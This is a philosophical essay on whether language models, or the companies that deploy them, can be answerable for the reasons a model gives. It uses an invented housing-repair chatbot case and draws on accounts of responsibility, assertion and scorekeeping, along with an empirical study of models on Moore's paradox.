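# Whether a language model can be answerable for the reasons it gives

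## What it means to answer for a reason

To be answerable is to be open to a legitimate demand for one's justifying reasons, and to other people's assessment of them. Philosophers have mostly studied answerability in adult humans, who can explain why they did something, defend it against objections, and take it back when the defence fails. The question now arises for large language models too, because some of the text they produce looks just like a person's reasons. Writers disagree about who, if anyone, answers for those reasons. Some hold that only a participant in the practice of making claims and meeting challenges can give a reason at all. Others treat the output as the speech of the company that runs the model, and still others think the model itself must carry some of the responsibility. Each position depends on an account of what answering is, and philosophers developed the main accounts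 with people and public bodies in mind.

In an invented case, a housing association, a non-profit landlord, handles repair requests through a language-model assistant on its website. In November a tenant writes that her boiler has broken down. The assistant classes the repair as not urgent and offers her a visit in six days. The reason it gives is that the forecast is mild, with no night below eight degrees. She replies that she has a newborn in the flat and asks the assistant to defend the decision.

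Somebody could explain the first reply without defending it. An engineer might find a cause by discovering that the association's instructions to the assistant include a line about keeping out-of-hours callouts down, and that the reply changes when she deletes it. The mild forecast is a justifying reason, meaning a consideration that someone offers in support of a claim or an act, and it can be good or bad whatever caused the sentence that mentions it. It is a fair reason for making a healthy adult wait but a poor one for making a two-week-old baby wait. Answering the tenant's demand would take more than a cause or a justifying reason. The tenant already has a reason, and she wants whoever made the decision to defend it in light of the newborn or withdraw it.

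People use the word "why" to ask for justifications and for other kinds of explanation. *Answerability without Answers* (Hubbs 2013) distinguishes them with two examples that build on the work of the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A diner who says she turned down bacon because she is allergic to it justifies her choice. A person in a sneezing fit who says that sneezing evolved to ward off pathogens names a real benefit of sneezing but does not justify it. For Hubbs, the difference is that the diner avoids bacon because she sees it as harmful, whereas a sneeze is not guided by anyone's view of anything. A language model's reply that saves the association a callout fee may serve a purpose in roughly the way a sneeze does, and the word "because" in the reply does not settle whether anything weighed the weather as a reason.

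### Darwall's account of a demand

The tenant's second message contains a fact, that there is a baby in the flat, and a demand. Darwall (2007), in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, separates the two with the case of someone standing on your foot. You might get him to move by letting him see that you are in pain, and a grimace would be enough, without your addressing him. If he sympathises, he will regard the pain as a bad thing that anyone who can stop it has reason to stop, and he happens to be able to. Alternatively, you might demand that he get off, as the person whose foot it is. He can sensibly accept the demand as a reason only if he accepts your authority to make it. He must then also grant that you will have a complaint against him if he stays where he is. Darwall calls this a second-personal reason, one that exists only because one party can address another and has the standing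 to require something of him.

Darwall then imagines a man who scrupulously avoids stepping on other people's feet. He treats the rule against it as the weightiest reason there could be, but denies that anyone, including God, may demand that he follow it. His conduct is faultless, yet he believes he answers to no one. A housing assistant could be in the same position. Suppose the association's instructions put every household with a baby at the head of the queue, and the assistant never gets one wrong. The tenant would have a working boiler by morning, but it would not follow that the assistant owed her an account of anything, so a record of good decisions is not, by itself, evidence of answerability.

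People who contradict themselves break a rule of logic, but Darwall points out that this alone gives nobody else the standing to demand consistency from them. People acquire that standing when they set out to work something through together. The tenant has a stronger basis for standing, because she has a tenancy and her landlord has a duty to repair. A student who asks a chatbot to check a proof has no such relationship with it, unless the exchange itself counts as a joint undertaking.

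Darwall's theory has four core notions, each defined in terms of the others: authority over someone, responsibility to someone, a valid claim, and a second-personal reason. You have authority over me, for instance, when your valid claims give me second-personal reasons to comply and I am responsible to you for complying. Darwall concludes that no premise from outside this circle can yield a conclusion inside it. The usefulness of holding someone responsible is therefore the wrong kind of reason, and cannot show that anyone has the authority to do so. Darwall does let consequences count within an argument that already assumes the authority. On his account, then, the worry that harm would otherwise go without a response cannot make a language model or a company answerable, even if the worry is sound.

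The remaining condition, according to Darwall, is that whoever makes a demand must suppose that the addressee can recognise the authority behind it and hold himself to it. I cannot intelligibly hold you responsible for acting on a reason that you could not appreciate even after I had pointed it out. By contrast, I can believe that you ought to take your medicine, and just tell you to trust me, without supposing that you could ever see why. Darwall argues that the condition holds even between unequals. A sergeant may order a private to do ten pushups and remind him that disobedience means detention. If she means the reminder as more than a threat, she has to think that he would be to blame for disobeying and that he could see this for himself. She therefore credits him with an authority that they share, the authority to hold himself to account.

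Korsgaard, in *Autonomy and the Second Person Within*, a commentary on Darwall, calls such suppositions felicity conditions, meaning conditions that must hold for a demand to succeed. When the tenant asks the assistant to defend the decision, she supposes that it can recognise her claim and hold itself to it, but it may be unable to do so. She may also have addressed the wrong party. If a repairs manager at the association receives her message, the demand can succeed with the manager even if the assistant was unable to receive it. Darwall's test concerns the addressee's capacities, whereas Robert Brandom's account, which *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) applies to language models, concerns a social practice in which speakers keep score of one another's commitments and entitlements.

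### Attributability, answerability and accountability

Darwall uses "answerable" and "accountable" more or less interchangeably, but other philosophers distinguish them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* traces the argument to Gary Watson, who in 1996 distinguished attributability from accountability. An action is attributable to a person when it comes from her own values and so shows where she stands. Accountability concerns whether other people may demand certain conduct of her and respond adversely when they don't get it. Levy, in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, describes Watson's test for accountability as whether it is fair to apply sanctions. An action can therefore be attributable to someone who isn't fully accountable for it. A man's cruelty may reflect his own values, but Watson thought that others should perhaps moderate their blame if squalid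 circumstances had made it overwhelmingly hard for him to learn respect for the standards he broke.

David Shoemaker added answerability as a separate form of responsibility in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011). According to a review of his later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, attributability involves assessments of character, answerability involves assessments of judgement, and accountability involves assessments of a person's regard for others. In one argument, Shoemaker uses the example of a serial killer's mother who judges her son to be worthless but still cares for him. Her caring reflects who she is, but Shoemaker thinks it would be pointless to ask her to justify it, because she has no reasons to offer. So the attitude is attributable to her, but she is not answerable for it.

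Shoemaker uses two stories about a married couple, George and Martha, to separate answerability from accountability. In the first, Martha hints every year at the sort of anniversary present she would like, but George misses the hints and brings home carnations, her least favourite flowers, until she gives up in quiet disappointment. In the second, she finds proof of his affairs and comes at him with a golf club. Shoemaker thinks George is merely answerable in the first story, where his judgement disappoints Martha, and accountable in the second, where he has violated a demand that defines the marriage.

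Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker that shares his main title, argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. She defines it as being open, in principle, to a demand for justification, which she holds makes sense only for things that reflect a person's evaluative judgements. Asking someone to justify their height, for example, makes no sense. Smith argues against treating attributability as a separate kind of responsibility by pointing to obsessive-compulsive disorder, which explains much of a sufferer's conduct although most people do not hold the sufferer responsible for it. Explaining conduct is therefore not enough for responsibility. She also changes the carnation story so that Martha finally blurts out, resentfully, that she doesn't like carnations. George and his conduct are the same as before, so Martha's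 outburst can hardly have changed the kind of responsibility he bears. Smith says the two original stories differ in how badly he behaved.

Smith's case against the third category seems stronger than her case against the first. She admits that she doesn't know how to settle the disagreement over people like the killer's mother, though she suspects that the mother does have reasons because of a shared history. She also admits that her own account has an unsolved problem. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder do appear to act on mistaken evaluative judgements, and Smith has to explain why these don't count. This problem is a large one for language models, because much of the argument about them is over what it takes for behaviour to reflect a judgement at all.

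If Shoemaker is right, something could be open to one kind of response but not another. We might then assess an assistant that consistently favours cheap decisions somewhat as we assess a person's character, though nobody could sensibly punish it. Smith's account rules out this split, because it makes evaluative judgements necessary for any kind of moral responsibility. But she grants that legal punishment may have further conditions, which is a reason to keep "answerability" and "accountability" distinct in practice. Answerability concerns whether anyone owes the tenant a defence of the decision, and accountability concerns what blame or penalty others may impose on whoever owes it if the defence is bad.

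*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) also puts answering before blame in its account of how people should oversee AI systems that act with some independence. The person in charge of the system must first answer for what happened. She may justify it, by denying that it was a fault, or excuse it, by admitting the fault but disputing the blame. The housing association could justify its decision by saying that its only engineer on duty was at a flat with a gas leak. Or it could offer an excuse, admitting that a baby's presence should have changed the decision but saying that nobody had mentioned one.

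### Being answerable with no answer to give

Hubbs rejects the assumption, in Shoemaker's argument about the killer's mother, that it is senseless to demand reasons from someone who has none. His counterexample, again from Anscombe, is a petty thief who, when asked why he stole, can say only that he felt like it. The thief has no justification, but he accepts that the question applies to him. People sometimes ask "why?" to learn something they don't know, but Hubbs takes the example to show that they also ask it to get the other person to defend or disavow what he did. A thief who cannot defend his theft can still disavow it by admitting that it was wrong. Being answerable, in this sense, is being "responsible for defending or disavowing" what one did.

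Disavowal takes different forms in different cases. A person who intends to wreck your couch can drop the intention, and a person who is already wrecking it can stop. The thief can't undo the theft, so he can only give up any claim that it was legitimate. Hubbs says the same of the mother, who may be unable to stop caring but can acknowledge that the caring lacks justification. In doing so, she treats the question as a fair one. It makes sense to scold a puppy that destroys the couch, but not to ask it to justify itself.

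The tenant's demand could therefore succeed without any defence of the decision. She could ask for no more than an admission that the mild forecast was no reason to leave a newborn without heating, and an engineer at the door that night. Language models complicate this because they can produce the admission so easily. Hubbs thinks the mother's ability to communicate that the question is fair counts in favour of her being answerable, and a model can generate the same words. But his argument starts from people who already make judgements and act on them, and it shows that they remain answerable when their reasons run out. It gives no reason to think that producing the right sentence would make something answerable if it didn't already make judgements and act on them.

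What someone has to answer for also depends on what they knew. Anscombe's example, which Hubbs retells, is a man who pumps water into a house without knowing that somebody has poisoned it. It is wrong to insist that he justify pumping poison, since he didn't know he was doing it, though he may have to justify not knowing. Similarly, the tenant cannot fairly ask why the first reply left a baby in the cold, but she can ask why nothing in the repair process checked who lives in the flat. Ignorance is no longer an excuse after her second message.

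She loses nothing if the cause of the first reply cannot be recovered. Baum and colleagues give the example of a research-group leader whose AI secretary keeps declining meetings with a student until the student has in effect lost her supervisor. They argue that the student is still owed an answer even if the group leader cannot reconstruct which considerations the software weighed. The student's claim rests on the leader's duties to her, though a technical explanation would help the leader meet it.

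### Accountability to a forum

Scholars of public administration approach the subject through institutions. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) wanted a way to tell whether officials and agencies of the European Union were accountable to anyone. He complained that "accountability" had become a vague term of praise, and he defined it narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a superior or a journalist.

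The actor usually first informs the forum about what it did, the forum then questions whether the information is adequate or the conduct legitimate, and finally the forum judges. Bovens connects answerability with the questioning, so his "accountability" covers more than the philosophers' term does. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman who cannot fine anybody may still be very effective at securing redress, and because some forums give rewards. Scholars disagree about whether the definition needs consequences at all, and Bovens sides with those who say it does.

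He insists that openness is not enough, because an agency can publish everything and still face no one who will scrutinise it. By that standard, posting the assistant's instructions online would not make the housing association accountable for its boiler decisions, although it would make the tenant's complaint easier to argue.

Bovens's definition requires much less of the actor's inner life than Darwall's does. A housing association easily meets it, with a complaints panel or an ombudsman as the forum. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies a very similar definition and finds that in too many cases people cannot question an AI system or discuss its conduct with it, "let alone sanction it". The first two complaints look too strong for a chat assistant, since the tenant can question it for as long as she likes and will get a reply each time. But Bovens also requires an obligation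 to come forward with an account, and the assistant could keep replying without having one. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) similarly warns against confusing answerability for a judgement with a system's capacity to respond to its users.

### The parts of a deployed model

"The assistant" can refer to several things that differ in what they could contribute to an answer. The developer is the company that trains the model, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it with its own customers or staff.

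| Part | What it is | In the boiler case |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training sets and that turn input text into output text | The same numbers serve every tenant, and her message leaves them unchanged |
| System prompt | Standing instructions, usually the deployer's, that the software places ahead of the conversation | Contains the line about out-of-hours callouts |
| Conversation text | Everything in the exchange so far, which the software feeds back in for each new reply | Contains the forecast and the newborn |
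| Reasoning trace | Text that the model produces before its reply while working towards it, often out of the user's sight | Might mention callouts, the weather, both or neither |
| Stated justification | The reasons in the reply itself | The mild forecast |
| Memory store | Notes that the software keeps from one conversation and inserts into later ones | Could carry the newborn over to next week's exchange, if the association has turned it on |
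| Organisations | The developer and the deployer | An AI company and the housing association |

Several of these cannot answer for a reason. The stated justification is what the tenant wants defended, so it can hardly be the defender. The system prompt, the conversation text and the memory store are records, which can contain a reason, as a letter can, but cannot answer for it. The reasoning trace may be useful evidence of where the reply came from, but it is also text that the tenant could ask someone to defend. The weights alone are not a natural addressee either, because they produce nothing until the software runs them on a particular conversation. That leaves the organisations and the running model, meaning the weights as run on her conversation with the prompt and any notes in place.

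*When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* accepts that a system can take part in generating and revising a judgement, but insists that it must be clear who has to explain the reasons overall, who may revise or withdraw the judgement, and by what procedure a counterexample can change it. In the boiler case, different parties hold these powers. The running model may be able to move the tenant's appointment to tonight, if the association has connected it to the booking system. It can't delete the line about callouts from its own instructions, but a repairs manager could do so in a minute. The developer can retrain the model but has never heard of the tenant. Both organisations may also have influenced the reason she was given, because a model's rationales can depend on its prompt and on fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose. *Follow the Norm* (2026) discusses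 both influences. It also follows earlier work in treating several actors as answerable for an AI system's design, use and outcomes, and lists "the problem of many hands" among the obstacles to holding any of them to account. When the tenant asks "How can you defend this?", "you" could mean the running model, the association or the AI company, and nothing on her screen shows which.

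## The view that only a participant in the practice can give reasons

When the tenant asks how "you" can defend the decision, she may well mean the running model. On the participant view, that would be a mistake, because the model takes no part in the practice of making claims and answering challenges to them. The American philosopher Robert Brandom gives the fullest account of that practice in *Making It Explicit* (1994), where he uses it to explain what meaning is.

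### Brandom's account of a claim

Brandom starts with how a claim changes things between people. Suppose a man tells his neighbour that the shop on the corner is open. He has taken on a commitment, so he must defend the claim, act on it or take it back. He has also licensed her to rely on it. She can walk to the shop without checking, or tell her sister that it is open, and if her sister asks how she knows, she can send her sister to him.

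Brandom distinguishes this commitment from entitlement, which is the right to make the claim. Someone who says the shop is open when he has no idea whether it is has the commitment without the entitlement. Brandom holds that people normally grant each other entitlement by default, since no conversation could start if every claim had to be defended first and every defence needed another. Once someone reasonably challenges a claim, the speaker has to restore his entitlement, perhaps by saying that he has just come from the shop or by naming the friend who told him. If he can't, he should withdraw the claim.

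The man can also lose his entitlement by making other claims. For Brandom, two claims are incompatible when commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. If the man adds that the owner has locked up and gone to Spain, he is committed to both claims because he made them, but he is entitled to neither until he gives one up.

Brandom distinguishes the commitments a speaker acknowledges from those that follow from what he said, whether or not he realizes it. If a man says that a shop is open, and the shop is the only chemist's in the village, he is committed to the chemist's being open, even if he thinks it is a sweet shop.

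Brandom calls the way speakers keep track of one another's commitments and entitlements scorekeeping. *Week 4 Notes*, a set of course notes on his work, describes understanding a speech act as knowing what the speaker commits herself to, what would entitle her to it and which other commitments it rules out. Each speaker keeps her own score for everyone, herself included, and there is no official score. The scores can differ, because the neighbour may attribute commitments to the man that he doesn't acknowledge. The score also doesn't settle the facts. Brandom points out that people appraise assertions in two fundamentally different ways, asking whether the speaker was entitled to make the claim and whether it is true. Someone who accurately repeats the official forecast is entitled to what she says even if a frost arrives overnight.

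### What asserting commits a speaker to

Philosophers who define assertion by commitment often don't specify what that commitment involves. Marsili, in *The definition of assertion*, divides it into two parts. The first is liability to criticism if the claim turns out to be false. He calls this accountability, which is narrower than the usual sense because it covers only false claims. The second is discursive responsibility, the duty to respond to legitimate challenges. The speaker must show that the claim is true, defer to whoever told her, or take it back.

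Either part can occur without the other. In one of Marsili's examples, a man at a dinner with colleagues bets that two absent co-workers are in bed together, although he knows they are away for more mundane reasons. If someone asks how he knows, he can reply that it was only a guess, but his colleagues may still blame him when they find out he knew otherwise. By contrast, someone who agrees to argue that eating children is commendable, as Jonathan Swift did in satire, has to defend each claim against challenges, but nobody may criticise her for saying something false.

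On Marsili's full definition, a speaker asserts something when she utters a sentence with that content, thereby presents it as true, and takes on both parts of the commitment. He adds the second condition to deal with an example based on the work of the philosopher Peter Pagin, in which somebody announces "I hereby commit myself to the proposition that Socrates never existed." She has accepted the liabilities but hasn't claimed anything about Socrates. A language model's reply plainly contains sentences with the right content and seems to present them as true, so the dispute is over whether anyone takes on the commitment.

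Marsili also counts more things as challenges. He reads Brandom as counting only claims that contradict the original. On that reading, "He did not" would challenge "Prospero has brought some Prosecco", but "How do you know?" would not. Marsili thinks this is too strict, because the question creates an even clearer expectation that the speaker will defend the claim. By his standard, the tenant challenges the assistant as soon as she asks it to defend itself.

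Which challenges are appropriate depends on the speech act. Someone who makes a guess should be ready for "What makes you think that?", but can answer "Is that true?" by saying that she doesn't know. The housing association relies on the assistant's claims when it decides whether to send out engineers, so it can hardly treat those claims as guesses when a tenant complains, even if a notice on its website warns that the assistant makes mistakes.

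### A score sheet for the boiler

Suppose the tenant treats the assistant as a full participant, and the exchange continues until the next morning. The table gives her score.

| Move | What changes on her score | What the assistant would owe |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant offers a visit in six days because no night will be colder than eight degrees | Commitments to the forecast and to the claim that the repair can wait, with default entitlement to both | Nothing yet |
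| The tenant mentions her newborn and asks for a defence | The forecast stands, but entitlement to "the repair can wait" lapses | A reason why this weather is mild enough for a newborn, or a withdrawal |
| The assistant replies that eight degrees is mild for anyone | A further commitment, that a newborn will be safe in the flat without heating | A defence of this as well, if she challenges it |
| The tenant says that the bedroom is at thirteen degrees and that her midwife wants it at sixteen or more | Her claims are incompatible with the further commitment, and she can defer to the midwife | Grounds for doubting the thermometer or the midwife, or a withdrawal |
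| The assistant agrees that the repair is urgent | The earlier claim goes. The new one has the consequence that six days is too long | An earlier visit, or the name of someone who can arrange it |
| Next morning, in a new conversation, the assistant tells her that the repair isn't urgent | Two incompatible commitments, and entitlement to neither | A choice between them, and a reason for it |

The newborn is a reason to doubt that the weather justifies waiting, not a reason to doubt the forecast, so an assistant that responded by proving the forecast correct would have answered a challenge that nobody made. In the third row, a bad defence adds a commitment that is harder to defend than the original. In the fifth row, agreeing doesn't end the assistant's obligations, because it is now committed to something that requires a different booking.

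The last row assumes that yesterday's speaker and today's are the same. A human clerk would still be bound by his admission in a new conversation. But if the association has not turned on the assistant's memory, the new conversation does not include the assistant's admission, and the tenant may be the only one who still has it on her score.

### The case against counting models as participants

All the entries in the table are the tenant's. According to *Asymmetric Communication*, the human does all the scorekeeping in every conversation with a language model. The paper defines this asymmetry by three conditions. First, only the human enforces standards of correctness. Second, only humans bear commitments and are accountable for what follows when someone acts on an output. Third, an output has standing only if people take it up, so a reply that nobody reads has none. If the tenant reads the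 reply and rejects it, she gives it the standing of a rejected move.

On this account, the model supplies candidate moves, and people decide what they count as. *Asymmetric Communication* therefore objects to the word "hallucination" for a model's false statements, since a model without commitments has nothing that could fail to match the facts. The paper also applies this account to groups of models. Ashery and colleagues have documented interacting models settling on shared conventions. The paper regards these conventions as stable patterns that only people can give the status of norms, even though the models might look like a community making its own.

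No test of a model's behaviour could overturn this conclusion, because the paper's criterion is "positional". Speakers can undertake commitments only if they stand in a practice of mutual assessment, where others can challenge and sanction them and they have to bear the consequences of losing their entitlement. The paper accepts that some models can report on their own internal states to a limited degree, but denies that this, or any gain in capability, would put them in that position. It leaves open whether future institutions could do so.

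The first condition is the hardest to accept. A housing assistant can tell the tenant that she has entered the wrong postcode, or refuse to rebook a visit until she confirms her address, and she will usually comply. Correction therefore appears to go in both directions. A defender of the paper could reply that she decides whether the assistant's correction counts. But she also decides whether to accept a human clerk's corrections. If the clerk is a participant and the assistant isn't, the difference must come from something about the clerk, or about his place among other people, that doesn't depend on her.

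In *Meaningful Interaction with Unreal Speakers?*, a keynote talk to dialogue researchers, Schlangen (2025) says the difference is that the clerk is a person. He argues that assertion requires personhood and that language models are not persons, so they do not assert. He also presents the reverse argument, that models assert and are therefore persons. Schlangen connects assertion with personhood through commitment, which he thinks exists only if breaking it can have consequences for the speaker. A person is a single individual who keeps herself going and whom nobody can restore once she is lost, whereas someone else owns and maintains a chatbot and can restore it from a backup. Schlangen concludes that only the person has reasons to care for herself, and that this makes her open to sanction. Butlin and Viebahn, whom he cites, also defend openness to sanction as a condition for assertion.

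Schlangen describes a chatbot's output as loose talk. It can lead people to believe things, but it doesn't entitle them to rely on those beliefs as they could rely on someone's word. Suppose the tenant tells a health visitor that no cold nights are coming, and the health visitor asks how she knows. If a clerk had told her, she could pass the question back to him, which the philosopher Sanford Goldberg calls epistemic buck-passing. If a chatbot had told her, Schlangen says, she would have to answer the question herself, and she may not expect that. He doubts most remedies. When users abandon a bad model or a company retrains it, the result is accountability "only in aggregate", and adding a source to every claim fails because the attribution is as unreliable as the claim. That seems too pessimistic when the source is a link the tenant can open, since a weather service does take responsibility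 for its own forecast. But she could not use a link to find out who takes responsibility for the judgement that a newborn can wait.

A different argument begins with what people owe a chatbot. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, reserves the word "assertion" for speech that passes on knowledge because the speaker gives her word. His argument has six steps:

1. A cooperative speaker must have discursive respect, a disposition to give the other person's goal in the conversation its proper weight and to act accordingly.
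2. Present-day language models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. So they are incapable of cooperative speech.
4. Asserting requires the ability to pass on knowledge in the way that fully successful assertions do.
5. That ability requires the ability to speak cooperatively.
6. So present-day language models cannot assert.

Almotahari supports the second step indirectly. He argues that in a cooperative activity, respect from one person creates a duty to return it, because benefiting from a partner's respect without returning it is freeloading. If someone asks a lost-looking stranger at a station whether he needs help, then says she was only curious and leaves as he starts to explain, the stranger has grounds for complaint. But someone who closes a browser tab while a chatbot is still replying owes it neither an explanation nor an apology. If the chatbot had discursive respect for her,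 she would owe it some in return. Since she doesn't, he concludes that the chatbot has no such respect for her.

Almotahari rejects the suggestion that a model could have a substitute for respect that serves the same function. He argues that anything that served the same function would create the same duty, so the closed tab rules out the substitute as well. He accepts that people can acquire knowledge from a model, perhaps in the way animals acquire it from one another's signals. The tenant could then learn about the weather from the assistant without taking its word for anything.

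Closing the tab on a chatbot shows what people believe they owe it, and they could be wrong. Almotahari gives a reason to think they are right. He suggests, as one possibility among several, that discursive respect is due only to creatures that disrespect can harm, for instance by making them feel small, and he grants that a model with this vulnerability would be due such respect. But being disposed to give someone's goals their proper weight doesn't obviously require being vulnerable to such harm. If a system could have the disposition without the vulnerability, its users might owe it nothing even though it took their goals into account, and the argument would fail at the second step.

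Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, bases his argument on how language models work. He argues that moral responsibility requires an agent who bears commitments. Such an agent must be able to take its actions as its own and must have "intrinsic intentionality", meaning states that are about something for the agent itself. Someone who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't has made a mistake, whereas a thermometer that wrongly shows 22 degrees has only malfunctioned, because its reading is about the temperature only for the people who use it. Keshet holds that language models, like thermometers, lack intrinsic intentionality.

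His title refers to the way a model produces text. At each step the model computes a probability for every token, a word or piece of a word, that could come next. The software then takes the most probable token or draws at random from the more likely ones. The same prompt can therefore produce different replies. Keshet argues that this variation is random and involves no choice, since nothing in the process evaluates the alternatives or endorses the result. He says much the same of reasoning models, which may generate several lines of working but select among them by likelihood, consistency or an external score.

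The fact that a random draw is not a decision gives Keshet's conclusion little support. If the software always took the most probable token, nothing would be random, and he would still deny that the model had chosen. He also says that responsibility requires a kind of free will that consists in responding to reasons and owning one's actions, and that doesn't depend on indeterminism. His conclusion therefore rests mostly on the claim that models lack intrinsic intentionality, for which he relies on older arguments by John Searle and Stevan Harnad that manipulating symbols according to rules cannot by itself give the symbols meaning. His account of training is also incomplete. He says that sampling plays no part in it, which fits the first stage, when a model learns to predict existing text. Developers now usually add reinforcement learning, in which they sample replies from the model, score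 them and adjust the weights. The scoring creates no commitments, but assessments of a model's earlier replies do shape its later ones.

Keshet and *Asymmetric Communication* agree that current models bear no commitments, but they would require different things of a future model before saying that it did. Keshet would require evidence of something inside the system, which no change in people's attitudes could supply. *Asymmetric Communication* would require the model to have a place among those who assess one another.

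### Whether users could make a model a participant

The main objection is that other people can grant someone a place in the practice. In a passage that Schlangen quotes, Brandom calls commitments "creatures of the practical attitudes of the members of a linguistic community". People create them by regarding and treating one another as committed. The tenant treats the assistant as committed in every row of the table. If thousands of tenants do the same, and the association honours what the assistant tells them, Brandom's theory seems to imply that the assistant has commitments. *Asymmetric Communication* comes close to conceding this, since it says that human scorekeeping confers normative standing and denies that this standing is a capacity. But then its verdict on present models depends partly on how people treat them, and many users already demand that chatbots justify themselves.

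A defender of the participant view can reply that the practice needs players as well as pieces. If a chess set has lost a pawn, the players can use a bottle cap, which then has all the powers of a pawn because they treat it as one, but it doesn't play chess. In Brandom's account, a participant acknowledges her own commitments and keeps score of the commitments of the people she talks to, who also keep score of hers. On this reply, users can give a model's outputs a standing, as the players do with the bottle cap, but they can't make the model a speaker unless it can keep score too. A weaker reply is that the tenant's attitude doesn't settle the matter because scorekeepers sometimes make mistakes. They do, but the objection would return once enough people agreed with her.

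The reply creates a problem for *Asymmetric Communication*. If participation depends on doing something, evidence about what models do is relevant after all, even if it could never be enough. Defenders of the reply also have to explain how children become participants. Parents hold a small child to what she said long before she can keep score well, and she presumably learns to partly because they do. Almotahari says that people manage the very young rather than blame them for being uncooperative, which fits a toddler better than a child of eight. The child becomes a participant at some point between those ages, and what she has learnt to do by then matters.

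### Testing whether models keep score

A participant in the practice has learnt, among other things, to work out from what people say what they must believe or know in order to say it. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested language models on a puzzle that involves this skill. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed in 1942 that nobody can sensibly say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", although the two halves may both be true. The usual explanation is that the speaker implies a belief by saying that it is raining, then denies having that belief.

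The researchers took 200 simple statements, such as "The side gate is closed", and gave each three endings. One was Moore's ("but I don't believe that"), one was harmless ("but that's okay") and one was a contradiction ("but it isn't"). They told the models that someone called Robin had sincerely made the statement, and asked whether what she said made sense. The twelve models, tested with and without reasoning traces, were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven open-weight models from three families. Overall, the models accepted the harmless sentences most often, then Moore's, then the contradictions, which is the same order in which people rank them. Rewording Moore's sentences did not raise acceptance in any family, so the models were not just recognising a familiar string of words.

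The answers also depended on what Robin was doing. In one version, a teacher asks her to read out the sentence on her worksheet and add a comment of her own, so she no longer vouches for the first half. This version raised acceptance of Moore's sentence by 53 percentage points with reasoning traces and 40 without, but raised acceptance of the harmless sentences by only 6 and 15 points. It had little effect on "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", in which Robin disbelieves something that isn't on her worksheet. Acceptance of that sentence fell by 4 points with traces and rose by 10 without.

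A scorekeeper would reach these judgements by thinking about Robin's position. To see whether the models did, Zheng and colleagues wrote descriptions of twelve situations that differed in the facts, Robin's evidence, her beliefs and what she was doing. They asked each model how likely she was, in each situation, to make the statement, deny it, say that she didn't know or utter Moore's sentence. Separately, they told the model what she had said and asked how likely it was that she had been in each situation. If a model derives its second set of answers from the first, the two should fit the formula

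$$L(s \mid u) \propto P(s)\,S(u \mid s)$$

$S(u \mid s)$ is the probability that a speaker in situation $s$ says $u$, and $P(s)$ is the prior probability of $s$. $L(s \mid u)$ is the probability that a listener who hears $u$ should assign to $s$. If a speaker in some situation would never utter Moore's sentence, $S$ is zero, so $L$ must be zero too, however common the situation is.

The two sets of answers were often inconsistent. Suppose a woman has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe, but her fear makes her believe that it isn't. In situations like this, Claude Haiku, all the Gemma models and three of the four Qwen models ruled out that she would say "It is safe, but I don't believe that". Yet when asked who might have said it, the same models included her. With reasoning traces, the models on average accepted between 27 and 58 per cent of the situations they had ruled out, depending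 on the model family. Without traces, the range was 2 to 34 per cent. Only one of the twelve models was consistent in every situation when it used a trace.

The traces suggest another source for the correct judgements. Where Moore's sentence came without any context, the models rejected it in 70 per cent of the traces by citing a rule, either naming Moore's paradox or stating that sincere assertion implies belief. No trace in any setting contained an inference from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she could assert. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers. They warn that a trace may not reflect the computation behind an answer, so the mismatch between the two sets of ratings is better evidence than the traces.

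This is limited evidence that the models do not keep score. None of the open-weight models has more than 36 billion parameters, and the researchers acknowledge that larger proprietary models may differ. The comparison with people covers only judgements of whether a sentence makes sense, so people's ratings might be inconsistent in the same way.

In another result, most of the models predicted that the frightened woman would say the walkway was unsafe, although her own evidence contradicted this and so, in Brandom's terms, she had no entitlement to claim it. The models may simply have been right about her, since the researchers had asked how likely she was to say it, and frightened people do say such things. The result is therefore not clear evidence that the models treat believing something as enough to license claiming it.

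The tenant needs the assistant to keep score in a conversation it is taking part in. When she mentions the newborn, it would have to recognize that its claim about waiting has lost its support while its claim about the forecast has not. Zheng and colleagues asked the models only about Robin's claims, not about the models' own.

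## The view that the company speaks through the model

Some philosophers think that a company can speak through a machine much as a landlord speaks through a clerk. A clerk can tell a tenant that her repair will wait six days, and what he says binds the landlord even if he had no part in the decision and thinks it is wrong. If a language model speaks for a housing association in this way, it may not matter that the model keeps score of commitments badly or not at all, because the association can keep score for it. Defenders of this view can also reply to Schlangen's worry about passing questions back. When the health visitor asks the tenant how she knows that the repair can wait, the tenant can send her to the association.

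### Speaking for someone else

Words are proxy speech when one thing produces them and they count as the speech act of another. Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, start with the human case of a speaker who announces that the city council approves the money for a new bus station. Her words commit the council because it has authorised her to speak for it. She isn't approving anything herself, and may even have voted against the money. Green and Michel call the council the principal and the speaker its proxy.

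A form letter can do the same job with less thought behind it. In another of Green and Michel's examples, a Missouri tax official writes to a taxpayer who has underpaid, warning her that the state will add a charge if she doesn't pay the rest by the end of June. The philosopher H. P. Grice influentially argued that people mean something by their words only if they intend to affect the hearer partly by getting her to recognise that intention. The official probably has no such intention, since he is filling in a form. They argue that he still makes a demand on the state's behalf, as long as the state has authorised him and he stays within its existing commitments. The tax code commits Missouri to demanding a certain sum from anyone with a certain income, and his letter turns that general commitment into a demand on one person.

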